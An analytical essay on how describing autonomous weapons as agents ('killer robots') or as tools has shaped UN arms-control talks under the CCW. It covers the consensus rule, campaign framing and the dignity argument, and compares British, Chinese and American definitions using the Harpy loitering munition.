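# How framing AI as agent or tool changes arms control negotiations

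## The Geneva weapons talks and what framing means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020) gives a working example, the Harpy, which is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners and newspapers call them killer robots, and the two names reflect a disagreement that has run through the talks from the start. Calling the machine a killer implies that it decides who dies, which makes a ban the obvious remedy. Calling it a weapon implies that it is used by people, who already have duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed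 conflict.

Scholars, campaigners and governments disagree about whether describing these weapons as agents helped or hindered their regulation. Governments negotiating about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) face a similar choice of words, and they can draw on more than a decade of experience from the weapons talks.

### A treaty built for additions

The talks take place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980). The convention itself contains only general provisions, such as those on joining and amending it, and its annexed protocols contain the prohibitions on weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state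 must accept at least two protocols to join. According to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the convention had 128 parties in March 2025, but only 111 states had accepted the laser protocol and 99 the one on explosive remnants.

Any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (and at least eighteen of them) want a conference on the proposal, the UN Secretary-General convenes one, and the conference may then "agree" on a text. Article 8 sets out this procedure but contains no voting rule for the last step. It requires only that states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself.

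States adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, as Rosert explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021). This practice became the custom of consensus, under which a text passes only if no party objects. No state has to accept a protocol it dislikes, so a state does not need a veto to protect itself from unwanted duties. But consensus also lets it stop other states from making the rule for themselves inside the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how a few countries used that power in December 2021 to prevent progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions escaped the consensus rule only by negotiating their treaties elsewhere.

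Rosert argues that the parties could drop the custom. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that a procedure arising from a failure to decide did not set a rule for the future, and that the conference was free to choose another. She proposes keeping consensus as the aim, with a two-thirds majority as a fallback, and thinks a majority could make the change. She may be too hopeful about that, because she relies on rule 18 of the rules of procedure. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), that rule sets the quorum, the number of states that must be present, but not the number that must agree. Rule 34, on decisions, only refers back to Article 8. A vote to change the procedure would therefore meet the same objection as any other vote.

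A determined state can also obstruct a meeting earlier, when the parties confirm its rules. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules in November 2024 only in return for limits on observers, so the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting informally. Russian objections to the rules also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings in November 2026, according to Farge (2026) in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

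The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference roughly every five years. The treaty provided for a review only if ten years passed without any conference; the five-year interval dates from the first review conference, in 1995–1996, as the United Nations' *Report of the Second Review Conference of the States Parties* records. Between these meetings, expert groups do the detailed work. Despite its name, the Group of Governmental Experts, which covers autonomous weapons, is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and campaign groups. It does not make law. The parties give it a mandate, usually a sentence or two on what it may consider, and it reports back to them, also by consensus. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Every sentence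 in it is therefore provisional, and a state can give up one to win another until the end.

### The talks from 2013 to 2026

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the meetings up to 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists the 2026 meetings. The disarmament writer Løvold (2026) describes the October steps in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

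| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | CCW parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts |
| 2014, 2015, 2016 | Informal meetings of experts |
| 2016 | Fifth Review Conference sets up the Group of Governmental Experts |
| 13–17 November 2017 | First session of the Group |
| 2019 | Parties endorse the Group's guiding principles |
| 13–17 December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference |
| 2023 | Parties ask the Group to formulate elements of an instrument |
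| 4–8 March 2024 | First session under the new mandate |
| 8 November 2024 | Version of the rolling text |
| 18 December 2025 | Later version of the rolling text |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Session of the Group |
| 31 August–4 September 2026 | Session of the Group |
| 23 October 2026 | Draft of the next mandate |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 countries vote for a UN resolution on the subject |
| 16–21 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference |

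The last of these conferences gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states chose to finish drafting it before deciding whether it will be binding.

### One strike in three sentences

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some of its features, causes and remedies stand out. Suppose that a battalion sends up a drone with software that recognises army trucks. Forty minutes later the drone hits a lorry full of farm workers. A reporter might write any of these:

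- Agent frame: "The drone took the lorry for an army truck and decided to attack it."
- Tool frame: "The battalion struck a lorry with a drone and killed the farm workers inside."
- Control frame: "The battalion left a drone to hunt for forty minutes over a road that nobody was watching."

All three sentences can be true of the same event, but they lead readers to look for the fault in different places and so to want different remedies. The first makes the problem seem to lie in machines that make such decisions, and the natural demand is that nobody build them. The second leads to the commander, and to a court applying existing law. The third also leads to people, so it is easy to confuse with the second, but it draws attention to facts that the second leaves out and that new rules could address: how long the drone flew, over what ground, and who could have called it back.

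Real documents mix the frames, sometimes within a page. The Group's rolling text characterises an autonomous weapon as something that can "identify, select, and engage a target", which makes the machine the subject of all three verbs. Yet in 2020 the same Group considered, as a possible point of consensus, that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not machines", according to Digital Watch. These positions are compatible, just as people can say a thermostat "switches on" the heating without holding it responsible. Anthropomorphism, the ascribing of human traits such as judgement, intention or duty to a machine, begins when a speaker means "selects" in the sense in which a judge selects a sentence. To identify a text's frame, a reader has to look beyond the verb to what the text treats as the cause and who it says bears the duty.

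### How campaigns use frames

International relations scholars call people who press for a new international rule "norm entrepreneurs", and have studied how they choose their words. Rosert and Sauer summarise this research as showing that an effective frame is simple and concrete enough for outsiders to grasp at once, and that it stirs emotion, usually by invoking fear, bodily harm or a threat to something people hold sacred. For example, opponents of incendiary weapons spoke of burning Vietnamese children, and opponents of chemical weapons called those weapons uncivilised.

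A frame also has to build on views its audience already holds. In what the literature calls grafting, campaigners attach a new demand to an accepted norm. Those who wanted states to clear unexploded munitions, for example, pointed out that the debris slows a society's recovery from war, at a time when governments already cared about reconstruction. Stigma works similarly, but builds on an existing condemnation. Campaigners transferred the stigma of landmines to cluster munitions by calling them "de facto landmines". This works only if the audience can tell the condemned weapon from similar weapons it considers acceptable.

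Whether a framing spreads depends largely on whether a few established organisations, above all Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, take up the issue. Rosert and Sauer call these organisations gatekeepers. Small arms received both the gatekeepers' attention and a norm-setting process, while depleted uranium received neither.

Rosert and Sauer ask not only whether a frame suits its audience and the norms of the day, as earlier theorists did, but also whether it suits the thing it describes. Autonomy is a hard case because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, it leaves no characteristic wound, and an autonomous drone may look just like a piloted one from the outside. This makes it hard to stigmatize, which is partly why they call the phrase "killer robots" double-edged. The theory as a whole deserves some caution because it draws mostly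 on campaigns that won. Historians are less likely to study a campaign that failed, even if its message was simple, frightening and well-grafted.

### Five things a frame might change

A choice of words could affect regulation at several points, so asking only whether a frame worked is too coarse. Framing could decide whether an issue reaches the agenda and, once there is a draft, shape its wording. It could influence whether a paragraph ends up in a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration, and it could affect which states join. It could also change what armies do, which can differ from what their governments sign. Rosert and Sauer cite research that the landmine ban has restrained even states outside it.

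Success on one count can make success on another harder. A phrase alarming enough to put a weapon on the agenda might repel the military powers whose consent a CCW protocol needs, and a text bland enough for all 128 parties to accept might impose no obligations on any of them. By November 2026, autonomous weapons had been on the agenda for thirteen years, and there was a long draft text of uncertain legal force but nothing yet for states to join. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a wide scale.

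### How one would know

Timing is the easiest thing to check, because a frame cannot cause what came before it. Academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and spent several years alerting other experts. Political interest followed only after Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012–2013 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, when the CCW parties agreed to their first meeting on the issue. This order is consistent with framing having caused the political interest, but a gatekeeper's support, a coalition and a memorable name all arrived together, so we cannot separate their effects from the dates alone.

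Negotiators' own statements are more direct evidence of the mechanism. Rosert and Sauer report near-unanimous agreement among governments that civil society brought autonomous weapons into the UN's arms control discussions. This is good evidence that the campaign had influence but weaker evidence that its vocabulary did, since a diplomat can credit the campaigners without having been moved by the word "robot". Better evidence would be a delegation that changed its position and gave the description as its reason, preferably when it had nothing to gain by saying so. Such statements are hard to find because so much of the bargaining happens in private. States shut civil society out of the discussions on the 2023 mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, and Løvold describes the consultations of October 2026 as closed-door too. Diplomats told Farge that negotiators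 argued for hours over a handful of words on the last night of the November conference. Delegates evidently think that wording matters, but this does not show that one way of describing the machine persuades them better than another.

That leaves comparison with similar cases, and there are very few. Rosert lists the five CCW protocols and the two treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as the modern agreements of this kind, which makes seven in some forty years. Features that might explain success include an emotional frame, a leading state, visible victims, low military value, and a forum that allows majority votes. Even these five, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and seven treaties can cover at most seven of them, so many rival explanations will fit the same record. Rosert and Sauer, who compare three cases closely, concede that their method cannot rank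 the causes or show which combination would be enough for success.

The consensus rule makes failures especially hard to interpret. One party can block a text that the other 127 would accept, so we learn little from its failure about whether the frame persuaded them. Survey experiments avoid part of this difficulty by assigning the wording at random, but their respondents are not delegations acting on instructions from a defence ministry. The most credible claims about a frame will be narrow: that a phrase entered the talks at a known date, that particular delegations adopted it or gave it as a reason to refuse, and that a comparable negotiation without it went differently.

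## The view that agent language made regulation possible

In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings), asked for a group of experts to look into lethal robots. Three years later his successor's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) repeated the proposal and added a call for national moratoria. This time governments acted, and in November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. Between the two requests, campaigners had formed a coalition and taken up the name "killer robots".

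Some people credit agent language with making regulation possible. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could show governments the people whom those weapons had maimed. Autonomous weapons hardly existed and had maimed nobody, and a technical description of them as munitions whose software selects targets alarms few people outside the field. In their view, describing the machine as something that decides to kill let people see at once what was new about the weapon and why they might object to it even if it worked perfectly.

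### From roboticists to Human Rights Watch

The first warnings came from a few roboticists and philosophers. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that he saw no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from everyone else, and he later co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Humanitarian disarmament groups turned down the committee's request for help. The political scientist Charli Carpenter recounts this in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) and attributes the refusal to hype. Journalists had been comparing military robots with those in *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* since 2007, and campaigners feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. This complicates the view that agent language helped, because the associations that later made the name so effective at first kept away the organisations whose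 support the issue needed.

Article 36, a group that specialises in weapons and humanitarian law, was the first of these organisations to call for a ban. It compared autonomous weapons with existing ones that go off when a victim comes near, and argued that such weapons can rarely be used in a way that spares civilians. A landmine makes no decisions, but its user cannot know who will step on it. Campaigners could have built their entire case on this comparison, without describing autonomous weapons as making decisions.

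*Losing Humanity* (2012), a fifty-page report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, goes further. It opens with machines "starting to take the place of humans on the battlefield", and much of it compares the robot with a soldier. It argues that a soldier can work out what a frightened civilian intends, but a robot could not, and that a dictator would have reason to prefer robots because soldiers may feel pity or refuse to fire on their own people. It considers punishing the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and "the robot itself", and describes the robot as the actor that committed the crime but could not be punished for it, which is not how people write about landmines. The accompanying press release (Human Rights Watch, 2012) is blunter, warning against giving machines "the power to decide who lives". Even so, the report's main legal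 complaint is a traditional one, that the weapon could not distinguish civilians from combatants, and it defines a robot modestly, as a machine that senses and acts according to its programming.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, describe a friendly robot that walked across Parliament Square and handed out bumper stickers. Human Rights Watch (2013) reported that day that Steve Goose, the director of its arms division, had called for governments to reject the weapons "as repugnant to the public conscience". His phrase alludes to the Martens clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that campaigners read as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience. On that reading, public revulsion is itself a legal reason for a ban, so a name that provokes it supports the legal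 case as well as generating publicity.

The campaign's account does not explain everything that happened in those months. At the launch, Human Rights Watch also welcomed a US Department of Defense directive, which it read as keeping a person "in the loop" for up to ten years and described as, in effect, the world's first moratorium. But the department issued the directive on 21 November 2012, only two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, so the report can hardly have caused it. One major military power had therefore begun to regulate autonomous weapons on its own, under the dry title "Autonomy in Weapons Systems".

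### The argument from dignity

Engineers may one day remove the traditional legal objection. If the complaint is that a robot cannot tell a farmer from a fighter, then a robot that can tell them apart becomes acceptable, and so does one that hunts only where there are no farmers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), urged campaigners for this reason to put human dignity first, an argument that Heyns had already made to the UN's Human Rights Council in 2013. It runs like this:

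1. Killing a person is permissible, even in war, only if someone decides on it who understands what it means to take a life.
2. A machine cannot understand this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, the machine takes the place of the one who decides.
4. So nobody fit to make the decision has made it, and the killing treats the victim as an object, which violates the victim's dignity.

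Heyns supports the opening premise with existing practice. The Hague Convention requires combatants to be commanded by a person. People let machines call the lines at sporting events but not decide court cases, and legal systems are reluctant even to try absent defendants. He also draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. If Asaro is right, any killing without such a decision is arbitrary and therefore unlawful, in war as well as in peace. To support the premise about machines, Heyns observes that they "lack morality and mortality". A future machine might come to understand death, but that would take far more than the better sensors and software that would answer the legal objection.

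Most of the difficulty is in the claim that the machine replaces the human decider. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for enemy soldiers has decided to kill enemy soldiers, and may understand very well what that means. If the drone is his instrument, someone fit to decide has decided, and the argument doesn't show a violation of dignity. The conclusion follows only if the commander's decision didn't extend to the particular man killed and the machine chose him. Heyns does hold this. He writes that the distinction between weapons and warriors "risks becoming blurred", and that the robot has an autonomous "choice" of target. He has to keep "choice" in quotation marks because, on his own argument, a machine cannot really choose. His argument therefore requires the machine to be enough of an agent to displace the commander as decider, though not enough of one to make the decision itself.

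There is no contradiction in objecting to a machine taking the place of someone who should decide, without believing that the machine has a mind. Suppose a judge settles a verdict by tossing a coin. Nobody thinks the coin judged the prisoner, but he can still complain that a coin toss replaced a judgement, even if the verdict happens to be correct.

Opponents will answer that the judge left everything to the coin, while the commander chose the area, the hour and the kind of target. Heyns grants that people will remain in a "wider loop", in which they set the weapon's goals and switch it on. The dispute is then about how general a decision to kill may be before it stops being a decision about the person who dies. An artillery officer who shells a trench also does not choose among the men in it. Rosert and Sauer sensibly want people to keep meaningful control over each use of force, but this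 shifts attention from what the machine is to what the officer knows and can do.

Rosert and Sauer also address the objection that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Following Asaro, they answer that a death without a meaningful decision is meaningless, and that the victim loses the right to be recognised as human in dying. They add that a society in which no soldier has to live with having killed may lose touch with humanitarian norms. The point about society seems stronger, since a stray shell also kills people without anybody having decided on their deaths, and few would say that it violates their dignity. Critics also complain that "dignity" has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and that humanitarian law relies on both.

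This makes the argument durable, because it applies to soldiers as well as civilians and does not depend on how well the weapon performs. Heyns calls it "an overriding consideration": if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no degree of accuracy can justify letting them, even if they would save lives on average. A campaign for a complete ban needs a reason of this sort, and describing the weapon purely as a tool does not provide one.

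### What science fiction did for the campaign

Few had tested the frequent claim among scholars that popular culture influences world politics. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events to learn how science fiction affected the effort to ban autonomous weapons. According to her 2014 account, the press used lurid language first and the campaign adopted "killer robots" as a defence, contrary to the common belief that campaigners chose the name to attract press attention. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, said that campaigners had learned from Tyrion Lannister in *Game of Thrones* to wear an insult as armour. The reasoning was that everyone would think of science fiction even if campaigners didn't mention it, so it was better to address it first and then turn to real weapons.

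The campaigners used the name in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, Carpenter reports, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and meaningful human control. At the first expert meeting in Geneva, in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator on the floor. Science fiction was most useful there to people who wanted to make the campaign look unserious. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy showed a still from *Terminator 2* at the start of a talk that he promised would be "objective", and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, accused the coalition of "hype".

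Carpenter's account is sympathetic and relies partly on campaigners' explanations of their own choices, which may look more deliberate in hindsight than they were. It is still the best available account of what agent language did. The name attracted journalists and introduced the public to the subject, but negotiators used other terms in the talks themselves. Carpenter adds that Americans in a survey disliked the weapons just as much under a neutral name, so the label probably did not create the public's opposition, though it may have made diplomats aware of it.

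### From killer robots to digital dehumanisation

The campaign was slow to put the moral argument first. In 2019 Rosert and Sauer found that its message still emphasized the danger to civilians most. They attributed this to the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which had both won bans by calling the weapons indiscriminate. They wanted the campaign to focus instead on how an automated system reduces its victim, whether civilian or soldier, to "a data point".

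Its later vocabulary comes close to that image. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* uses the phrase in its title for any process that reduces people to data and then uses the data in ways that harm them. Jones, in an article also called *Digital Dehumanisation*, groups autonomous weapons with smart houses, facial recognition and predictive policing. The Buddhist organisation SGI, whose representative hosted a series on the theme for the coalition, values the phrase because it ties the issue to the present, which answers the accusation that campaigners were frightening people with the future.

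Machines still decide in this version (Jones's subtitle is "When machines decide, not people"), but the fear is now that they treat a person as a pattern to match, rather than that a robot has a will of its own. This suits the dignity argument better, because the offence lies in what happens to the victim and nobody has to imagine a machine with intentions. It also separates weapons that the older name grouped together, such as a drone that searches for human shapes, which reduces people to data, and a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which does not. However, it also covers facial recognition and predictive policing, which are not weapons and which the CCW cannot regulate, and a stigma that broad may not attach firmly to the weapons themselves.

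### Whether attention leads to rules

A sceptic can accept all of this history and still deny that agent language made regulation possible. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the campaign's emergence puzzling because it had no victims to show and no government sponsor, and campaigns against nuclear and explosive weapons were already competing for the same activists. They also think the issue was too complex for a simple, catchy message, though the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" seems to be one. They argue that a small group of professionals moves between disarmament organisations, bringing expertise and contacts, and takes up a new weapon when it has time to spare and wants to act before its rivals. The coalition's membership fits this explanation, since it included groups that had worked on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. But the explanation accounts better for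 why campaigners chose the issue than for why 117 governments agreed to discuss it within seven months of the launch. The contrast between Alston's request and Heyns's also suggests that the campaign mattered, though not necessarily its name.

The more damaging objection is that drawing attention to an issue does not regulate it. Campaigners can answer that attention has to come first, and that some governments credit civil society with bringing the issue to the UN, according to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots*. They can also point to the support that has followed. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the Geneva text.

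The dignity argument had little influence on that text. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that of the ten possible guiding principles the Group of Governmental Experts listed in 2018, five were legal and none mentioned human dignity. The argument most directly supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was still complaining that states had not dealt with those weapons.

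## The view that agent language delayed regulation

Some of the strongest supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons think the name "killer robots" has delayed it, as Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020. They accept that the name impressed the press and the public, because it conveys an existential threat and news items routinely carry a picture of the Terminator. But the same picture gives the subject what they call a "sci-fi-feel" and encourages the belief that the weapons do not exist yet, which opponents of a ban use to dismiss the talks as speculation. Rosert and Sauer share the campaign's aim but criticize its strategy. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members originally raised the alarm about these weapons.

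Other supporters of regulation make a related complaint about governments. They argue that if officials define an autonomous weapon as something that understands and decides much as a person does, no existing weapon will meet the definition, and governments can promise never to build one without giving anything up.

### How an image could hold up a treaty

People who hold this view argue that the term "killer robot" makes newcomers imagine a humanoid machine that goes to war with purposes of its own. Nobody has built one, so a government that does not want a treaty can truthfully say that the weapon does not exist, and can add that diplomats should not write rules for something nobody has seen. The talks continue as an exchange of views. Meanwhile, engineers hand more and more functions to software in existing weapons, which seem outside the scope of the talks because they look nothing like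 the imagined robot.

Governments did argue this way. France told the Geneva meeting of 2016 that autonomous weapons "are future systems: they do not currently exist". In 2017 Russia objected to a preventive ban because humankind's understanding of such weapons was still "rather approximate". Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) quotes both statements. A UNODA summary of the April 2018 talks still lists the existence of the weapons among the points under discussion. That November Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained to the House of Lords that although almost every delegate in Geneva wanted humans to keep ultimate control, the Group had agreed only to talk for another year. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

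Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, worries about the last step, in which real weapons escape notice. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he observed that people sometimes defend a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous" in the way a killer robot would be. He thinks this defence misses the point, because a weapon may leave people with too little control long before software performs all of its functions.

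The first step has less support. Neither the French nor the Russian statement mentions robots, and a government can call rules for any new weapon premature. Rosert and Sauer themselves recount that in the 1970s diplomats filed blinding lasers under "future weapons" and found napalm more urgent, so a weapon can evidently seem futuristic without anyone describing it as an agent. Agent language may still make the future seem further off. A blinding laser was clearly a matter of engineering, but a machine with its own intentions might never be built, and a government that waits for one can put off rules indefinitely.

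### Definitions that no weapon could meet

Britain is the clearest case. The doctrine that its Ministry of Defence published in 2017 defines an autonomous system as one that is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and uses that understanding to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. British diplomats had set an even stricter standard in Geneva the year before, when they said the machine would have to appreciate what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why".

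A good corporal ordered to hold a bridge until the refugees have crossed will stay if a second column of refugees comes into sight, because he knows what the order was for. Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems very unlikely ever to acquire such abilities. Language models now carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions, so that claim was too strong, but it fairly described the weapons armies had at the time.

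The ministry also said that it had no plans to develop or acquire autonomous weapons. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that this assurance could "appear progressive" while placing no constraint on British programmes. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had reached a similar view that April. According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, the peers called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and said that it "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". They wanted it changed within eight months. The government replied that it would await the outcome in Geneva, although the peers thought its own wording was helping to prevent an agreement. In 2019, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government was still pointing out that the Geneva group had not agreed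 on a definition.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the British had picked up a non-technical sense of "autonomous", related to free will. To roboticists the word means only that a robot has sensors and that a computer program controls it.

China's definition is demanding in another way. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics that Chinese diplomats put forward in April 2018:

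- lethality;
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

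Only the last of these has much to do with whether a machine is an agent. The fourth describes an indiscriminate weapon, which humanitarian law already forbids, and militaries have little obvious reason to want the third, a weapon that cannot be switched off. Kania thought that a ban on weapons of this description could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising all others, including fully autonomous weapons that can be switched off.

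Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the list to sort weapons into two groups. "Unacceptable" systems have all five characteristics, and states could prohibit them by a legal instrument modelled on the blinding laser protocol. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these. Reaching Critical Will noted at the time that a system had to have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, so the ban would not cover a weapon that lacks any one of them.

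Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons, published by states and international organisations between 2012 and 2020. Some are based on the machine's abilities, such as understanding or learning, and others on the tasks people no longer do, such as choosing the target. The definitions used by the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross are of the second kind, so they cover weapons that already exist. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that a futuristic definition can help regulators get ahead of a technology. They object that it draws attention away from weapons already in use or close to it, and that it lets a government renounce "autonomous weapons" while giving up only hypothetical ones. Weapons that don't meet the definition are left with an unclear status, or officials group them with simple automatic devices.

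Their own proposal complicates the case against agent language, because it defines an autonomous weapon as "an artificial agent". They take the term from computer science, where an agent can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It does not need understanding or free will. A program that follows fixed rules can qualify, but a landmine does not, because it only reacts when somebody steps on it. This suggests that the word "agent" does not by itself make a definition unattainable, and that the difficulty starts when officials model agents on human beings.

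### One munition under three definitions

Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI, shows why the choice between agent and tool language matters. According to Enemark, it finds enemy radars by their signals and attacks them without needing a communication link to an operator. Its design limits how long and where it can fly, but it apparently does not abort an attack when people come close to the radar, and operators cannot always deactivate it remotely.

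| Definition | Requirement | Does Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent and direction | No |
| | Decides on a course of action without depending on human oversight | In a thin sense |
| China, 2018 | Carries a lethal payload | Yes |
| | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, if the task begins after launch |
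| | Nobody can stop it once started | Doubtful |
| | Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No |
| | Learns and expands its abilities beyond expectation | No |

Harpy meets the American definition but not the British one. Suppose a commander sends it to destroy a radar so that bombers can get through, and then the bombers turn back. Hitting the radar no longer serves a purpose, but Harpy will still dive on the signal because it has no representation of what the attack was for.

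Two of the five answers under the Chinese definition depend on details, but Harpy would fall outside China's proposed ban either way, because it attacks only radars and does not learn new kinds of target. It may not count as an acceptable weapon either. China's 2022 paper reserves that class for systems that people can suspend at any time, and Harpy's operators may sometimes be unable to call it off. The paper does not make clear what should happen to a weapon that belongs to neither class.

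Whether Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon also varies under other governments' definitions. The Netherlands' 2017 definition fits Harpy closely, since it describes a weapon that engages targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it, knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, so its definition covers Harpy only if Harpy's limits are not tight enough for that exclusion. France would presumably have excluded Harpy, having declared that no autonomous weapon yet existed. Delegates in the same negotiation could therefore understand a ban on "autonomous weapons" as covering a munition already on the market or no existing weapon at all.

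### Whether the image produced the definitions

Britain set a high bar for autonomy before the campaign's imagery appeared, which counts against the view that the imagery led governments to do so. Drone Wars UK (2011) quoted a doctrine note, issued in March of that year, which held that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware". The note was issued twenty months before *Losing Humanity* and two years before the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Films and newspapers may have influenced the officials who wrote it, but the campaign's name cannot have.

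The ministry's note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), suggests an ordinary motive. It objected that people used "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably and that companies called their products autonomous when the military would not. It also recommended saying "remotely piloted aircraft" when talking to the media, because "unmanned" could cause confusion about the level of human control and so raise concerns about weapons. The ministry's later *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) said that its definitions mattered because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons".

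The best evidence that the idea of agency itself contributed to the delay is a 2018 British concept note, which Article 36 analysed. In it, the UK accepted that even simple mechanical devices might count as autonomous in a technical sense. In ethical and legal contexts, however, it took the word to imply "agency", something far beyond such devices, and it based its official definition on that sense. Officials who reason this way will conclude that no foreseeable machine is autonomous, even if they have no programme to protect. But the ministry did have programmes to protect, so the conclusion also suited its interests, and we can't tell from the note whether the reasoning or those interests came first.

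Comparing countries is more informative, and it suggests that demanding definitions did not cause the delay. If they had, states with modest definitions should have been readier to negotiate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that in April 2018 the United States, whose definition plainly covers Harpy, joined France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom in explicitly rejecting any move to negotiate new law. These states differed widely in how they defined the weapons. Israel refused to use agent language and told the Group that nobody should regard such weapons as "deciding" anything. Russia (2018) simply asserted that existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as such weapons. China, which had the narrowest definition of all, was the only major power to support a ban, though it told the campaign that it meant a ban on use and not on development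 or production.

The signs of a deliberate choice are stronger in China's case. Kania found a much broader definition in the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. She also noted that on the day China's diplomats called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. She suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate and left China free to develop such weapons while putting pressure on democracies. Her account also allows for a more innocent reading. The Chinese military prizes centralised control, so its leaders may fear a weapon that nobody can stop.

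By 2024, British ministers were judging definitions of autonomous weapons by the treaties they might lead to. In December 2023 another House of Lords committee had asked the government to adopt a definition much like the American one. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) declined to adopt any definition, on the ground that people tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests". The minister, Lord Minto, said in debate that a swift international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries", as Computer Weekly reported. These statements do not prove why officials wrote a demanding definition in 2011, before talks on the subject had begun in Geneva.

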